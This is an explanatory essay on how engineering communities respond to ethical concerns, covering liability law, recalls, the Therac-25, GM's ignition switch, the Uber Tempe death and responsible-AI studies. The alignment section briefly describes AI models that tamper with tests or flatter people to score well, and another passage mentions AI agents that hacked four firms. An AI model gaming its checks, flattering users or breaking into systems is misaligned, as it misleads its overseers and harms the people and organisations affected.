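# How engineering communities respond to ethical questions about the systems they build

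## The three communities and the ways they respond

Engineering ethics is the study of what engineers owe to the people their work affects. Its textbook cases are disasters that caused visible physical harm: the space shuttle Challenger explosion, the Ford Pinto fires, the Bhopal gas leak and the collapse of a hotel walkway in Kansas City. In a text that the University of Hawaii adapted for its software engineering course, Shannon Vallor and Arvind Narayanan observe that most of the textbooks deal with civil, mechanical and electrical engineers, and that software students may well wonder how any of it applies to them.

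An engineering community consists of the people who design and build one kind of system, together with the training, employers, journals and professional bodies they share. Its response to an ethical question is what its members say and do when someone tells them their systems may do harm. The three communities that matter most here are car engineers, software engineers, and the machine learning researchers and engineers who build systems that learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

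Car engineers work for large manufacturers and their suppliers, on models that take years to develop and must comply with safety law. Software engineers often release their work directly to users. Vallor and Narayanan describe web companies where one engineer or a small group writes a feature and, with little review by managers or lawyers, releases it to an audience that may include most of the world. Machine learning developed in universities and in corporate laboratories that worked like them. Researchers posted papers and code openly and ranked one another's methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers and a score. Teams competed every year from 2010 to 2017 on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The leading companies now keep most details of their strongest models secret, but they still publish benchmark scores when they announce each one.

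### Licences, liability and recalls

In the United States, licensing mostly doesn't separate car engineers from software engineers. State licensing laws exempt much of industry, and School of PE's *Why We Do Not See a Licensed Automobile Engineer?* places car engineering under that exemption. Machine learning has no licence either. The trade magazine Design World adds that engineers in most American firms need no licence, while many of those who sign off on roads, bridges and buildings do. The National Society of Professional Engineers wants to end the exemptions. Its *Licensure Exemptions*, last revised in 2023, argues that exempt engineers escape legal and ethical duties that bind licensed ones, even where their work affects public safety.

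Liability divides the communities more sharply. A carmaker is legally liable for a defective car, but software companies have largely avoided such liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) explains how, using four barriers to accountability that co-author Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. One is "ownership without liability," in which a company keeps its rights in a program while its terms of service disclaim responsibility for what the program does.

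The European Union is narrowing this gap. Its new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*. Manufacturers must compensate people for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, and the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product. If an injured person would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the damage, a court may accept proof that the defect or link was likely. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, but only three of the 27 member states had finished their national laws by late summer, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal for a directive on AI liability in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von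 der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want it back, while the centre-right thinks existing AI law is enough.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can also order a carmaker to recall vehicles with a safety defect and fix them free of charge. The carmaker can challenge the order in court, where the agency carries the burden of proof. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, according to NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*. Faults in a car's software count as defects in the same way as faults in its steering. Software sold on its own has no comparable regulator in the United States.

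The EU has recently created something similar for AI models. *Article 93* (AI Act Service Desk) lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman reserved recall for "extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It is still unclear how readily the Commission will use these powers. In early December it was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked four firms, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

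### How soon harm shows, and where it came from

When a car's brakes fail on the road, there are witnesses and a car that investigators can take apart. NHTSA collects complaints from owners and looks for patterns among vehicles of the same design, so its search for a cause starts with the design. The effects of a software error can appear just as quickly, but much further from their source. Vallor and Narayanan mention a mistake in Google's maps that led Nicaragua to send forces to its border with Costa Rica.

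Failures in machine learning are harder to notice and harder to trace to a cause. A model that treats one group of people worse than another may look fine in any single decision, and the difference appears only when somebody compares error rates over many decisions. Even then, the cause can be almost anywhere. Cooper and colleagues follow a model from the choice of task through the data, the type of model, the training and the monitoring after release. Different people work on each stage, often using a ready-made model from another company. Cooper and colleagues also imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can call any particular missed cancer part of the expected 6%, so nobody has to answer for it.

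People disagree about whether this is permanent. *No One to Blame* (2026) sets out nine conditions under which accountability for AI cannot be achieved, and one of its themes is that people cannot trace a chain of causes back through the system. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harms through reused models as a solvable technical problem. The history of cars gives their view some support, since people had to build complaint databases and set up defect investigations.

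The three communities overlap, and self-driving cars involve all of them because they are vehicles under safety law, run on software that the maker can update remotely, and use learned models for much of their perception. In November 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California had barred them from its freeways days earlier (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). An American company whose chatbot misread instructions would face no such recall procedure.

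### Alignment

Developers of a large AI model don't write its behaviour line by line, but set up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well. The scores may come from human ratings, automatic tests or another model. A model can score well without behaving as its developers wanted. For example, a model scored on whether its programs pass tests may learn to tamper with the tests, and one scored on human approval may learn to flatter. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Much of the argument is about these more capable systems, because people cannot easily score work they don't understand. Some people work on alignment because they fear existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.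 Others just want a coding assistant that does what they asked. The industry uses a separate term, responsible AI, for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, accountability and related harms of AI products.

### Five responses to one fault

In a hypothetical case, a carmaker sells an automatic braking feature that uses cameras and software to stop the car when someone steps into the road. A safety group drives the car at a dummy several hundred times by day and as many times at night. The car fails to stop in 2% of the daytime runs and 9% of the night runs. The group writes to the manufacturer that people who walk home from late shifts face a risk nobody asked them about.

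Denial is saying, without examining the concern, that the system raises no ethical question or cannot do the harm. For example, an engineer replies, "It's a brake. There's no ethics in a brake," without opening the test results. This is denial even if the answer turns out to be right, because the term describes how the engineer reached it.

Now suppose the team does open the results. It repeats the night runs and discovers that the group's dummy had a coating that reflects light unlike any ordinary clothing. With the dummy in a coat, the car fails in 2% of runs, the same as by day. The team publishes its logs and says, "We tested this again, and here is why we think the gap isn't real." This is reasoned rejection, which differs from denial in that the team examined the concern before setting it aside and gave reasons that outsiders can check. If a company says it has examined a concern but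 publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether its response is reasoned rejection or denial.

A team can also accept the 9% but pass responsibility for it to users, customers, managers or another team. Engineers might say, "The manual tells drivers that they're in charge after dark," or "The camera supplier sets the detection threshold." This differs from a reasoned rejection because the engineers accept that the harm occurs. Sometimes the assignment is fair, as when only the supplier can change the camera, but it is still worth checking whether anyone told the supplier.

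Other engineers respond with technical reframing, which means restating an ethical question as something they can measure, optimise or specify. They say, for example, "We'll get night detection above 97% on the validation set." The validation set is a stock of recorded scenes that they hold back for testing. Unlike engineers who pass responsibility on, they plan to do the work themselves. Most repairs need a target. But the safety group also asked whether the company should sell the feature in its present state and whether pedestrians should have a say, and a detection rate can't settle those questions. One way to judge how much the target leaves out is to ask whether the number could improve while the harm stayed the same. It could if all the recorded scenes came from well-lit streets.

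Taking a concern on means treating it as part of one's own work and giving up time, money or performance to address it. "We're not shipping this until it stops at night," the team says, and delays the launch by four months or adds an infrared camera at 60 euros a car. A team that sets the 97% target and then pays for the camera has given two responses, but only the second counts as taking the concern on, because the team gave something up. Large companies may well give several responses at once, with lawyers citing the manual while engineers fit the camera.

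### Opinion and uptake

Two years later a purchasing manager removes the infrared camera to save the 60 euros. Uptake means a lasting change in what engineers do, not just in what they say they believe. There has been no uptake here, although the engineers had taken on the concern and may still believe in it as firmly as ever.

Engineers' actions may not reflect their ethical beliefs. One engineer worries about pedestrians at night but has no authority to delay a launch. Another thinks the worry is overblown but fits a camera anyway because a safety standard requires it. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), an interview study of developers, found people who were committed to preventing harm but left the main responsibility with their users. Most of them understood responsibility in terms of money, customers and the law. The interviews predate the current generation of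 AI products, so they are poor evidence about today's developers, but they show that someone can be sincerely concerned about harm and still pass responsibility on to users.

What developers believe is not well established. *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) concludes that developers' values diverge significantly from those of the public, but also that research on AI developers is limited and often contradictory.

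Researchers can use a survey to estimate how common a belief is in a community, provided that the people who answered resemble those who didn't. Surveys reveal little about how people with that belief act at work. Interviews are better for learning people's reasons and how a decision was made, including who raised a problem, who overruled them, and what the deadline was. But they cover few people, who are describing their own conduct. Documents show what somebody knew or promised on a given date, though it matters who the intended reader was. A published policy is weak evidence of practice, while an internal memo that describes a problem and later comes out in a lawsuit is strong evidence of knowledge.

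Changes to the product are the most direct evidence of practice, but they reveal little about motive. Waymo's recall is a good example because the public record has dates. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, a software update on 6 November to reduce them, and three more cars in coned-off lanes a few days later. This first update did not fix the problem. Interviews and internal test reports would be needed to learn why it fell short and whether anyone at Waymo had expected that.

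## Denying that a system raises an ethical question

An engineer can dismiss an ethical question by saying that the harm is impossible, that the matter isn't about ethics or safety, or that it is too early to ask. Engineers who believe a harm is impossible look elsewhere for the cause of an injury. If they classify a fault as a nuisance rather than an ethical or safety problem, they may still work on it, but they weigh each repair against its price. If they put the question off, they may never return to it.

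### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with radiation. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), owned by the Canadian government, began selling the machine in late 1982. It treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. Making X-rays took an electron beam about 100 times as strong, which had to pass through equipment on a rotating turntable before it reached the patient. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a dangerous dose. In the earlier Therac-20, separate protective circuits kept the beam off when something was wrong. On the Therac-25, AECL's engineers relied mainly on software to do this. Their safety analysis of March 1983 left out programming errors, assuming that testing had reduced them. Yet they put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without explaining the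 figure.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses to six patients. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and government records. The first patient, a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, felt intense heat and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this wasn't possible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked the manufacturer, AECL, whether the machine could fire its electron beam without first spreading it out. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him that it couldn't. The physicist eventually estimated that the patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment.

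AECL did investigate the second injury, in Hamilton, Ontario. Its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault but suspected a switch that sensed the turntable's position. They redesigned this part of the machine and told hospitals that the hazard had fallen by "at least five orders of magnitude," or a factor of 100,000, but admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration that they weren't sure of the cause.

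That figure helped mislead the next hospital, in Yakima, Washington. A woman there developed a striped burn on her hip in December 1985, and the staff wrote to AECL. A technical support supervisor replied that the damage "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25," gave two pages of technical reasons, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The Yakima physicist later wrote that the staff hadn't believed the machine could be at fault after such an improvement in safety.

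In March 1986, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, gave a man roughly 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second instead of the 180 he was due. The console showed "Malfunction 54," which the manual didn't explain. Two engineers from AECL, the manufacturer, tested the machine for a day without reproducing the error. One of them reportedly said that the Therac-25 couldn't overdose a patient. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, AECL staff also told him that they knew of no such accidents. They suggested an electrical fault. An independent firm looked for one and found nothing, so the hospital put the machine back into service. Four days later it overdosed a second man, who died within three weeks, and the first man died that summer.

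Hager found the cause by working with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. She had entered "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake, and changed it to "e" for electron. If an operator made that correction fast enough, one part of the program kept the old beam settings while another moved the turntable to the new position. An AECL engineer tried this the next day and couldn't reproduce the error until Hager explained that the typing had to be quick.

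AECL's replies fell short of reasoned rejection, although they came with technical arguments and, at Tyler, a day of tests. The hospitals had no way to check the arguments, and Leveson and Turner point out that AECL surely knew about the Hamilton accident when its staff told Tyler that there had been no accidents. Failing to reproduce a fault doesn't show that it can't occur, particularly if the safety analysis left out the software. The engineers concluded from their design that something else must have caused the burns.

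The Therac-20 had the same bug as the Therac-25. A physicist in Chicago found that the bug only blew fuses on the Therac-20, because hardware circuits kept the beam off. AECL recalled the Therac-25 in 1987 and added hardware safeguards. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* that many hardware engineers still had great confidence in software, and that software often controlled the remaining hardware backups.

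### The General Motors ignition switch

Engineers at General Motors (GM) knew that some of their cars could switch off while moving, but didn't think this was a safety problem. The ignition switch in the Saturn Ion and the Chevrolet Cobalt turned too easily, so a bump from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "Run" position. That shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags.

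GM admitted the fault's history in a statement of facts agreed with the US Department of Justice (2015). Early versions of the switch failed GM's own test of the force needed to turn it. The engineer in charge wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and approved it anyway in 2002. Customers and GM's own test drivers soon reported stalls. In November 2004 GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries into a repair for new cars. Engineers considered a stiffer switch and a redesigned key. Changing the head of the key would have cost less than a dollar a car, but they closed the inquiry because none of the options was "an acceptable business case."

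The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance disagreed. He thought a sudden loss of power steering and brakes might be dangerous, and that GM should fix the switch whatever it cost. In June 2005 two of GM's safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could easily switch it off. GM then told a newspaper that it didn't consider this a safety issue. A writer at the Cleveland *Plain Dealer* mocked the company, since accidentally switching off a moving car was plainly dangerous.

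In 2014 GM hired Anton Valukas, a lawyer, to find out why it had taken so long to recall cars with a defective ignition switch. He reported that staff had seen the switch as a "customer convenience" issue, "something annoying but not particularly problematic" (excerpted on the GM news site GM Authority, 2014). One quality manager took this view even after experiencing a stall on the road himself, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, Valukas (2014) said that the engineers investigating the Cobalt didn't understand that the airbags would fail when the key turned. He blamed this for the long debate over whether repairs were worth the money.

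GM's engineers labelled the faulty ignition switch a non-safety issue when they opened the file, because a driver could still steer a stalled car to the side of the road. Nobody checked what else lost power with the engine. The label mattered because American law treats safety defects differently from inconveniences. A carmaker has five working days to tell NHTSA about a defect once it has determined that the defect affects safety. It can take as long as it likes over an inconvenience, and decide whether to fix it based on cost. The engineers studied the switch for years, but the most important part of their response was denying that it affected safety.

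Some critics don't believe that GM's staff were so ignorant. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, accused Valukas of constructing a defence against criminal charges. It pointed out that GM had lost a court case over stalling cars in the 1970s, and that in May 2004 GM executives had approved a safety recall of two other models because they could stall. In GM's defence, NHTSA had agreed that stalls weren't necessarily safety issues. But GM admitted to the Department of Justice that a senior manager had kept the word "stall" out of a 2005 bulletin to dealers to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. That is hard to reconcile with a belief that the regulator would have seen nothing wrong.

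By the spring of 2012, some GM staff knew that the ignition switch could disable the airbags. They concealed this from NHTSA and the public for about 20 months, which is different from denying that the switch raised an ethical question. GM has acknowledged 15 deaths, but DW's *GM deal with investigators* (2015) reports that the defect was linked to 124 and that GM agreed to pay $900 million.

### Prototypes and start-ups

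A start-up often doesn't know who will use its product, or whether anyone will. Its developers can accept that ethics matters in general but say their own system is too unfinished to raise ethical questions. *This is Just a Prototype* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2020) describes how AI developers in start-ups and similar teams ignored ethics. The paper predates the current generation of AI products, but developers of any unfinished system can still make the excuse in its title.

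In *Do-ers v. Postpon-ers*, Ustek-Spilda describes hearing a version of this denial at a London event for people who build internet-connected devices. She asked a developer who had just founded a wearable technology company whether she ever faced ethical challenges. "Ethics?" the founder repeated, as if she hadn't heard. She then said that ethics never made it onto her growing to-do list, and that she might have time for it one day, but not while starting a company. Ustek-Spilda heard this response repeatedly.

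A founder who says it is too early for ethical questions has a point, since worrying about every possible use of a product that may never sell can waste time she doesn't have. But a design is usually easiest to change at the start, and a prototype may already collect data from real people. One way to tell postponement from denial is to ask what would make her return to the question. An answer such as "before the first trial with patients" is a plan others can hold her to, unlike "maybe one day." Some machine learning researchers have made a similar objection to alignment, arguing that the systems it concerns are too far away.

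### A trial of "sticky stories"

Lack of time is a weaker explanation at a company that has staff to help with ethical questions. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours in 2023 watching meetings and talking to staff at a technology organisation with its own responsible AI team. That team offered templates, training and personal coaching, but most data scientists did as little with them as they could. One skipped the template's sections on fairness and filled in only what helped with her immediate task. Another group completed its forms afterwards to show clients that it had complied. When asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately replied, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project."

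The researchers suspect that news coverage is partly responsible. It presents unfair AI mainly as a matter of race and gender, so people whose projects involve neither may conclude that fairness concerns don't apply to their work. This is a guess based on one organisation, which didn't allow the researchers to record what people said.

Nahar and colleagues designed "sticky stories" to get past this reaction. These are short fictional accounts of harm from the reader's own system. In one, an AI system that schedules a company's elevator repairs gives low priority to an elevator that only one disabled employee uses, and he is trapped in it for hours. A language model produces the stories by listing people a system might affect, including unlikely ones, and pairing them with several types of harm. It then makes the results more surprising and concrete, and picks the two most severe.

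The trial involved 29 practitioners, most of whom weren't already advocates of responsible AI. Each examined one of their own projects, first listing possible harms without reading any stories. For a second task, on a different aspect of fairness, some read sticky stories and the rest read plainer ones that the model had written from a single simple prompt. Readers of the plainer stories spent 7.5 minutes on the first task and 8.3 on the second, and added 0.3 new categories of harm on average. Readers of the sticky stories spent 5.4 minutes on the first task and 16.6 on the second, and added 1.4 categories.

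One participant, who worked on code generation, began by saying of responsible AI (RAI), "I don't really believe in it," and listed no harms in two minutes. After reading a sticky story, the participant called it very implausible but then agreed that a model could overfit to English. At the end, the participant said, "I didn't know that certain things fall under RAI," so the objection had been partly about what the term covered.

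Everyone saw the stories in the second task, so practice might explain some of the improvement over the first. It can't explain the gap between the groups, because both had the same practice. The sticky-story group was quicker than the other group on the first task, which exaggerates its threefold increase in time, but it also spent twice as long as the other group on the second. Some of that time went on reading, and one participant worked through five stories in 31 minutes. The number of categories is also a limited measure, because a longer list may just contain more far-fetched harms, and the model had selected its stories for being severe and surprising.

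There is little evidence that the effect lasts. Two months later the researchers wrote to 25 participants and received nine replies. The six from the sticky-story group described changes such as stricter checks on training data, while the three from the other group reported mostly vague intentions. People who had made changes were probably more likely to reply. A story can evidently get a reluctant engineer to consider the question for a quarter of an hour, but uptake would require engineers to keep doing the checks when they next face a deadline.

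### Social and technical questions

Erin Cech, a sociologist who also has a degree in electrical engineering, attributes denial to how engineers learn to see their work. She describes a "culture of disengagement" in which engineers believe that technical skills are separate from social skills and worth more, and that they can and should keep culture and politics out of technical work. They also believe that people succeed or fail on merit, so an engineer can blame the poor for their poverty and see no reason to design for them.

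The interviewee in NSPE's *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014) described a laboratory that was building face recognition software to help autistic children learn to read expressions. High school students who visited the laboratory couldn't get the software to work, and one of them said, correctly, "It doesn't work on black people." Everyone in the laboratory was white, and nobody had thought to try it on darker skin. Asking the social question of who would use the software would have exposed an ordinary technical fault.

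In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), Cech followed 326 engineering students at four US colleges: a large state school, an elite technical school, a liberal arts college and a college that taught only engineering. She surveyed the students in their first year and again in their third or fourth. Eighteen months after graduation, she surveyed those who had taken engineering jobs. She asked how important three things were to a successful career: professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines. A fourth measure, social consciousness, combined the importance students placed on improving society, being active in their community, promoting racial understanding and helping others in need.

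All four measures declined during college, by more than Cech had expected, and they didn't recover among the graduates who became engineers. The students hadn't become indifferent, though. In the later college survey, her regressions estimated their scores at around 4 out of 5 on professional and ethical responsibilities, but below 3 on social consciousness.

Students who thought early on that their programme emphasised ethical and social issues gave higher ratings on all four measures later. The link was strongest for understanding the consequences of technology. This may be an effect of teaching, or it may be that students who already cared about ethics noticed more of it in class, since Cech measured emphasis by asking the students. The comparison between colleges also gives some reason to doubt that the teaching had an effect. According to a summary by UNC Charlotte, the four colleges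 differed in how strongly they emphasised these subjects, but their students' beliefs differed little. Even the two colleges with unusual teaching methods had similar results.

The study can't show that engineering education caused the decline, because it has no comparison group. Students of history or biology might lose interest in public welfare just as quickly between 18 and 22. The career questions are also worded so that a student who learns from an internship that employers don't reward ethical responsibility could give it a lower score without caring about it any less. None of the four measures covers whether students see social and technical questions as separate, so Cech's explanation remains an interpretation of the decline. The students are also from an earlier period. They must have entered college by about 2008, since the article appeared in January 2014 and follows them until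 18 months after graduation. Cech told NSPE that her sample was too small for the study to be the final word.

Her explanation fits the data scientist who saw no responsible AI concerns, and perhaps the engineers of self-driving cars who rejected the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whom to let die, as irrelevant to their work. It fits the Therac-25 and the Cobalt less well. A radiation burn and a stalled engine are technical problems by anyone's definition, and the engineers in those cases were wrong about how their own machines worked. A list of everything that lost power when the key turned would probably have helped the Cobalt's engineers more than better teaching about society.

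If engineers learn to separate the social from the technical, training might counteract that habit. For *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning* (2022), Cech and Finelli surveyed 120 working engineers in the United States, asking them to imagine discovering that their boss was falsifying data to make their division look better. Depending on the version, the data concerned toxic materials in a phone camera, how well the camera worked on different skin tones, its compliance with disability law, or reports of sexual harassment in the division. Only 19% remembered any undergraduate training in responsibility to public welfare, and 32% remembered training in ethical responsibilities.

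Engineers trained in ethical responsibilities were less inclined to call the issue irrelevant to their work, by one point on a five-point scale. For training in public welfare or in the consequences of engineering design, the difference was about 0.8 points. The links between training and comfort with reporting the boss were weaker and could plausibly be due to chance. Cech and Finelli describe the trained engineers as feeling better prepared to address public welfare issues, but the results they report are about relevance and comfort, which aren't quite the same as feeling prepared.

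The engineers came from a website that pays people for small online tasks, and they weren't a representative sample. They were recalling courses taken, on average, about nine years earlier. Engineers who care about ethics may remember such courses better, so the survey can't establish that the training changed anyone's mind. Seeing the issue as relevant also might not have led them to report it, because respondents overall leaned towards agreeing that reporting the boss would be outside their comfort zone.

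## Handing the question to users, customers or other teams

Engineers who accept that a system contributes to harm can still argue that someone else is responsible. They usually reason that the tool is neutral, serving good and bad purposes equally well, and that the user is responsible for the harm because the user chooses the purpose. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, quote an AI engineer who compared the work to making machines that make pipe. If a customer turned the pipe into gun barrels, the engineer said, "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun."

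Few tools are neutral in this sense, because designers make some uses easier than others. Another of Widder and Nafus's interviewees provided tools for face detection, which finds faces in an image. His team removed parts that would have made it too easy to build a face recognition system, which identifies whose face it is. Anyone could still train such a system, but it took more work. Researchers also don't treat their methods as neutral when they describe the benefits. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) point out in *Dead Zone of Accountability* that machine learning papers often advertise benefits to society, while many people assume that defending those claims isn't a researcher's job. Researchers who can foresee benefits well enough to advertise them can probably foresee some of the harms.

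The user usually does make the choice, but it may be badly informed or come too late. A driver who has heard that a car can drive itself will take risks that a better informed driver wouldn't, and a driver with one second to react has hardly any choice.

Even if a tool is neutral and its user chooses how to use it, it doesn't follow that the user bears all the blame. Suppose a man tells a shopkeeper that he is going to stab his neighbour, and the shopkeeper sells him a carving knife. The knife is neutral and the man chose to use it, but the shopkeeper is also to blame. Putting all the blame on the user assumes that only the last person to act is responsible.

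### Driver error

American carmakers relied on that assumption for decades before 1966, when Congress passed a vehicle safety law after Ralph Nader attacked the industry's designs. They blamed road deaths mainly on driver error and promoted driver education and stricter enforcement of traffic law.

Drivers make many errors, but the statistics that seemed to confirm the industry's account depended on what people counted as a cause. Two drivers might each glance away from the road and hit a tree at 30 miles per hour. In one car the steering column collapses, and the driver gets out with bruises. In the other, the column drives back into the driver's chest and kills him. The police officer at each crash writes "inattention" on the form, because that was the last thing the driver did before the impact. An analyst who adds up thousands of these forms will conclude that drivers cause nearly all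 crashes, and will learn nothing about steering columns because the form has no box for them. The forms record why the cars hit the trees but not why only one driver died, which is a problem engineers can work on even if nobody ever stops drivers from glancing away.

People still cite driver error in much the same way. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, told a Senate committee that the large majority of the 36,560 road deaths in 2018 were directly linked to human error. It also said that collision avoidance technology could prevent many crashes, so it didn't treat human error as a reason to leave cars unchanged.

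Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, notes that "human error" generally refers to errors by operators, not designers. The aviation accident investigator Jerome Lederer objected to this in 1974, saying that a verdict of pilot error didn't explain why an accident had happened. He wanted separate categories, including one for errors that the aircraft's design had induced.

### The death in Tempe

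Driver assistance and self-driving software have complicated the old account, because the person at the wheel may not be driving. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over if it failed. According to the NTSB, she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was looking at work messages on a different phone.

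The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time it changed the label it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber's developers also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent.

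Uber had designed the software to wait one second before braking hard, so that a false alarm could clear or the operator could take over. If a crash was unavoidable after that second, the software wouldn't brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking, whose radar might have interfered with Uber's. When a British research group recreated the crash with a dummy and a standard Volvo, the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

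Uber knew that pedestrians crossed in the middle of the road, and its trainers used motorised dummies to teach operators to watch for them. In effect, the company made its operators responsible for a hazard that its software couldn't predict.

People are very bad at this kind of monitoring, and they get worse as the automation improves, because there is less to notice. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine.

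The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their inattention as contributing factors. It also mentions Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

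Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The day after the crash, a newspaper quoted Tempe's police chief saying that Uber was probably not at fault. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. The county attorney there, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. She gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the judge. Vasquez's lawyer replied that because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was "not a question of if but when."

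Before Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away. It changed the frequency of its own radar so that the Volvo's automatic braking could stay on. It also programmed the software to expect people to cross anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software correctly identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact. It is easier to see what to fix after a death, but Uber could have made all these changes before the crash, while Vasquez could only have watched the road.

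### The moral crumple zone

Elish's term for someone in Vasquez's position is a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the system and of the people who designed it.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading they relied on instead was wrong. Newspapers blamed human error in their headlines, and one mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end of its story.

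Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft rather than flying by hand. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane. Elish adds that American regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, if the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can have failed.

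Elish's concept fits Tempe only partly. She was writing before the investigators had finished, and they concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. That was probably enough time for Vasquez to prevent the crash. But she was the only person prosecuted, and she hadn't made the decisions to remove the second operator and disable the Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Google's engineers avoided creating such a position. They decided that they couldn't reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a person in difficult situations, and changed the focus of their programme.

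### The verdict against Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it. In April 2019 George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

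McGee admitted he had been wrong to be distracted, and settled separately with Angulo and the Benavides family, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer and went to trial, arguing that it shouldn't have to pay for what a distracted driver did. In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the jury found the way Tesla had designed and introduced Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive. Tesla owed about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

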